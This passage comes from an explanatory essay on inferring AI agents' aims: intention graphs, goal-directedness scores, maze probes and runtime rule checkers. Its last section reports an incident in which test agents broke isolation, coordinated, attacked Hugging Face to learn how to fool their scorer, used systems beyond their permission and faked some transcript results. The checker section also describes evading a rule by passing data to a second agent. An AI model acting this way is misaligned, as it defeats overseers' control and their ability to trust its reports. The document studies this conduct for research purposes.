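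1. Describe each situation by a few simple facts, such as what a cook is holding and whether the soup is ready. Situations with the same description become one state in the graph.
2. Watch the agent, and count how often it takes each action in each state and where that action leads.
3. Name a desirable situation and the action that would complete it, such as standing at the serving counter with soup and handing it over. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this a desire.
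4. Work backwards through the graph to find the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from each state. This probability is its degree of intention there.
5. Choose a commitment threshold, and disregard any intention below it.

Suppose a robot at the charger docks 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves for good. From the corridor, it goes to the charger 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves for good. Its intention to dock is 0.9 at the charger and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the corridor. An observer with a threshold of 0.75 would attribute the intention to the robot only once it had reached the charger.

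A lower threshold lets the observer explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the intentions she attributes to it will go unfulfilled. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure both effects so that she can weigh one against the other.

The researchers tested the method on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps, in two kitchens. In the smaller kitchen, two agents trained together earned an average reward of 387.9. When an agent that acted at random replaced one of them, the average fell to 21.6. In the other kitchen, where the agents had to pass items over a counter, the averages were 395.0 and 7.6.

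With a threshold of 50 per cent, the graphs showed that the trained pair in the smaller kitchen had divided the work, with one agent cooking and the other serving. In the other kitchen, the method often could not detect any intention in an agent paired with an imitation of a human player. The agent was waiting for onions about 80 per cent of the time.

In one state, an agent holding a dish stood in front of a pot of finished soup. Its intention to serve, measured as the probability that it would do so, was 0.505. This was close to a half because the agent often left the serving to its partner. The program explained the agent's next action, picking up the soup, by calculating that it raised the probability of serving by 0.08 on average. With a threshold of 51 per cent, the program would have reported no intention to serve, although the agent would have behaved the same way.

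The degree of intention is a prediction of whether an agent will fulfil a desire. If every path on a grid leads to the charger, a robot that moves at random has a degree of intention of 1 for reaching it. If a robot always leaves a wet mark on its way to charge, the mark scores at least as high as charging does. The random cook is a useful check on whether random behaviour explains a high score, since it rarely fulfilled any of the desires, but it doesn't help separate goals from side effects.

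The method also can't yet handle desires to keep something true, such as staying off lava. It can represent the drying rule only if the observer has already included "wet" among the facts. The observer must also think of the desires herself. The 2024 paper recommends looking at the parts of the graph where the agent has no apparent intention and proposing new desires to explain them. This could reveal an aim she had overlooked, but she could also keep adding desires until she had turned every frequent action into one.

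For a language-model agent, the hardest step would be the first one, reducing long transcripts to a manageable number of states without losing the facts that reveal the agent's aims.

### How far a model pursues a goal it was given

It is easier to give a model a goal and measure how well it pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. They define goal-directedness as

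GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it doesn't solve the task perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements contained random errors. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. Two random blocks make a tower of 16 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to average 17.8 but averages only 17.2, its goal-directedness is (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or about 0.67. The random baseline causes no trouble here because it involves stacking random blocks rather than typing random text.

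The researchers tested each of a model's skills separately, then simulated how well the model would do if it used them all fully. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Many took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored so close to 1, the score for full goal-directedness, that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short. Newer models may well behave differently.

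A score of 0.67 doesn't show why the model fell short. It may have preferred to finish quickly, or it may have had trouble combining skills it could use separately. The measure counts both as a lack of goal-directedness, although only the first looks like a competing aim.

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated mazes written as text. It chose the best moves less often as the mazes became larger or gained more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

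Arghal and colleagues then added a key. The model fetched it in every run when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17 per cent of runs when the door was removed and the key was useless. By Ward and colleagues' test, the key was mostly a means, because the model usually ignored it once the way was open. But in the mazes without a door, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Some pickups could have been accidental, since the model collected the key automatically when it entered the key's square.

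A model may also make a wrong move because it represents the maze incorrectly. Behaviour alone often can't show whether this has happened, as Bellot and colleagues' limits on prediction imply. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The probe identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was less accurate about walls.

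On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes came from a faulty picture of the maze and not from a lack of purpose. There are only four possible moves, so an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look right by chance, and the 58 per cent needs to be compared with that rate. The real maze was also a slightly better predictor of the model's moves, about 87 per cent of which were optimal in the real maze and 83 per cent in the reconstructed one.

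The researchers also leave open whether the internal picture that the probe found affects the model's behaviour. When they replaced activations with ones from an altered maze, the model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once.

### Checking an agent against a rule

If a person already knows which rule an agent must follow, software can check the agent's actions as they happen. The software needs only the facts at each step and a little memory, without a candidate class, random baseline or model of the environment.

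Suppose an agent that has read a confidential file must get approval before it sends anything outside the company. This rule has the same form as the drying rule, with reading in place of blue, approval in place of brown and sending in place of yellow:

H((send ∧ O read) ⇒ (¬read S approved))

The automaton with the states Dry, Wet and Broken can therefore enforce the rule. A program placed between the model and its tools moves the agent to Wet when the agent reads a confidential file, blocks anything it tries to send while in Wet, and returns it to Dry when approval arrives. The rule holds regardless of the agent's aims, as long as the program detects every confidential file, approval and outgoing message.

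The agent could still get around the rule by passing the contents to a second agent inside the company. The second agent has never opened the file, so its checker starts in the Dry state and lets it send the contents out. To prevent this, one checker would have to follow the information across both agents.

Some rules also give the checker no action to refuse. An agent that must eventually report a security breach hasn't broken the rule by staying silent, because it could still report the breach later. A deadline would let the checker detect a failure to report, but the checker still couldn't make the agent write the report.

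An agent's refused command is some evidence of its aims, because it shows what the agent would have done. But an agent might try to send a confidential file because it intends to leak it, or because it has forgotten that the file is confidential. Whether the agent tries again after the refusal would be better evidence of its aim.

### The motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR judges in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked mainly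 to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

They based this partly on the agents' own words. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons they gave, allowing several per agent.

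| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI model had to pick each agent's main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff had no time to check the tags in detail.

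The agents' situation is arguably stronger evidence than the tags. They had already worked out how to produce the correct proof for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a proof obtained in the wrong way. Many were also confident that nobody could solve their task in the permitted way. More answers would have been little use to these agents, but information about the scorer might have helped them fool it. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test, because the agents kept going after they had the answers.

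The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the proofs they already had. An inference method that assumed the agents understood the scorer correctly would have treated days of their work as pointless, and might have inferred that they wanted to break into computers for its own sake. METR avoided this mistake because it could read what the agents believed.

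That evidence has weaknesses too. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, do most of the reading, and found that it often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically. At least 96 transcripts showed commands or results that the agents had faked, though all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. A checker that relied on those transcripts would have received false information. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board or showed signs of the intrusion, so the investigators had no comparison group of agents that had done neither.

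#### Would a formula have been clearer?

A formula would state some parts of the case more clearly than prose. The instructions asked for

correct proof ∧ obtained in the permitted way

whereas many of the agents seem to have been aiming for

correct proof ∧ accepted by the scorer as obtained in the permitted way

One condition holds without the other when an agent gets the proof in some other way and fools the scorer, as the agents were trying to do. Logic also suits the rule they broke: at every step so far, if the agent uses a system, it has permission to use it. One agent recognised the breach, writing in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But "permission" would need a careful definition, because some agents treated the other agents on the message board as a reasonable authority.

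METR's judgement about the motive is harder to write as a formula. "At least once, learn how the scorer works" describes an outcome but omits that this was the main reason for the attack, that it was a means of passing the test, and that it rested on a false belief. The agents also never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR investigated, so a method that counted only successes would give no evidence that they wanted one.

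Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A condition on one agent's trace can't explain this if the goal was for other agents to pass. An observer would have to combine the traces of hundreds of agents into one record and look for a condition on that record. She would also have to allow for agents that had little to lose because they thought the scorer would reject them anyway.

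METR's explanation can be tested. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, new copies given the scorer's code at the start should be much less likely to attack. METR couldn't run this test on the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
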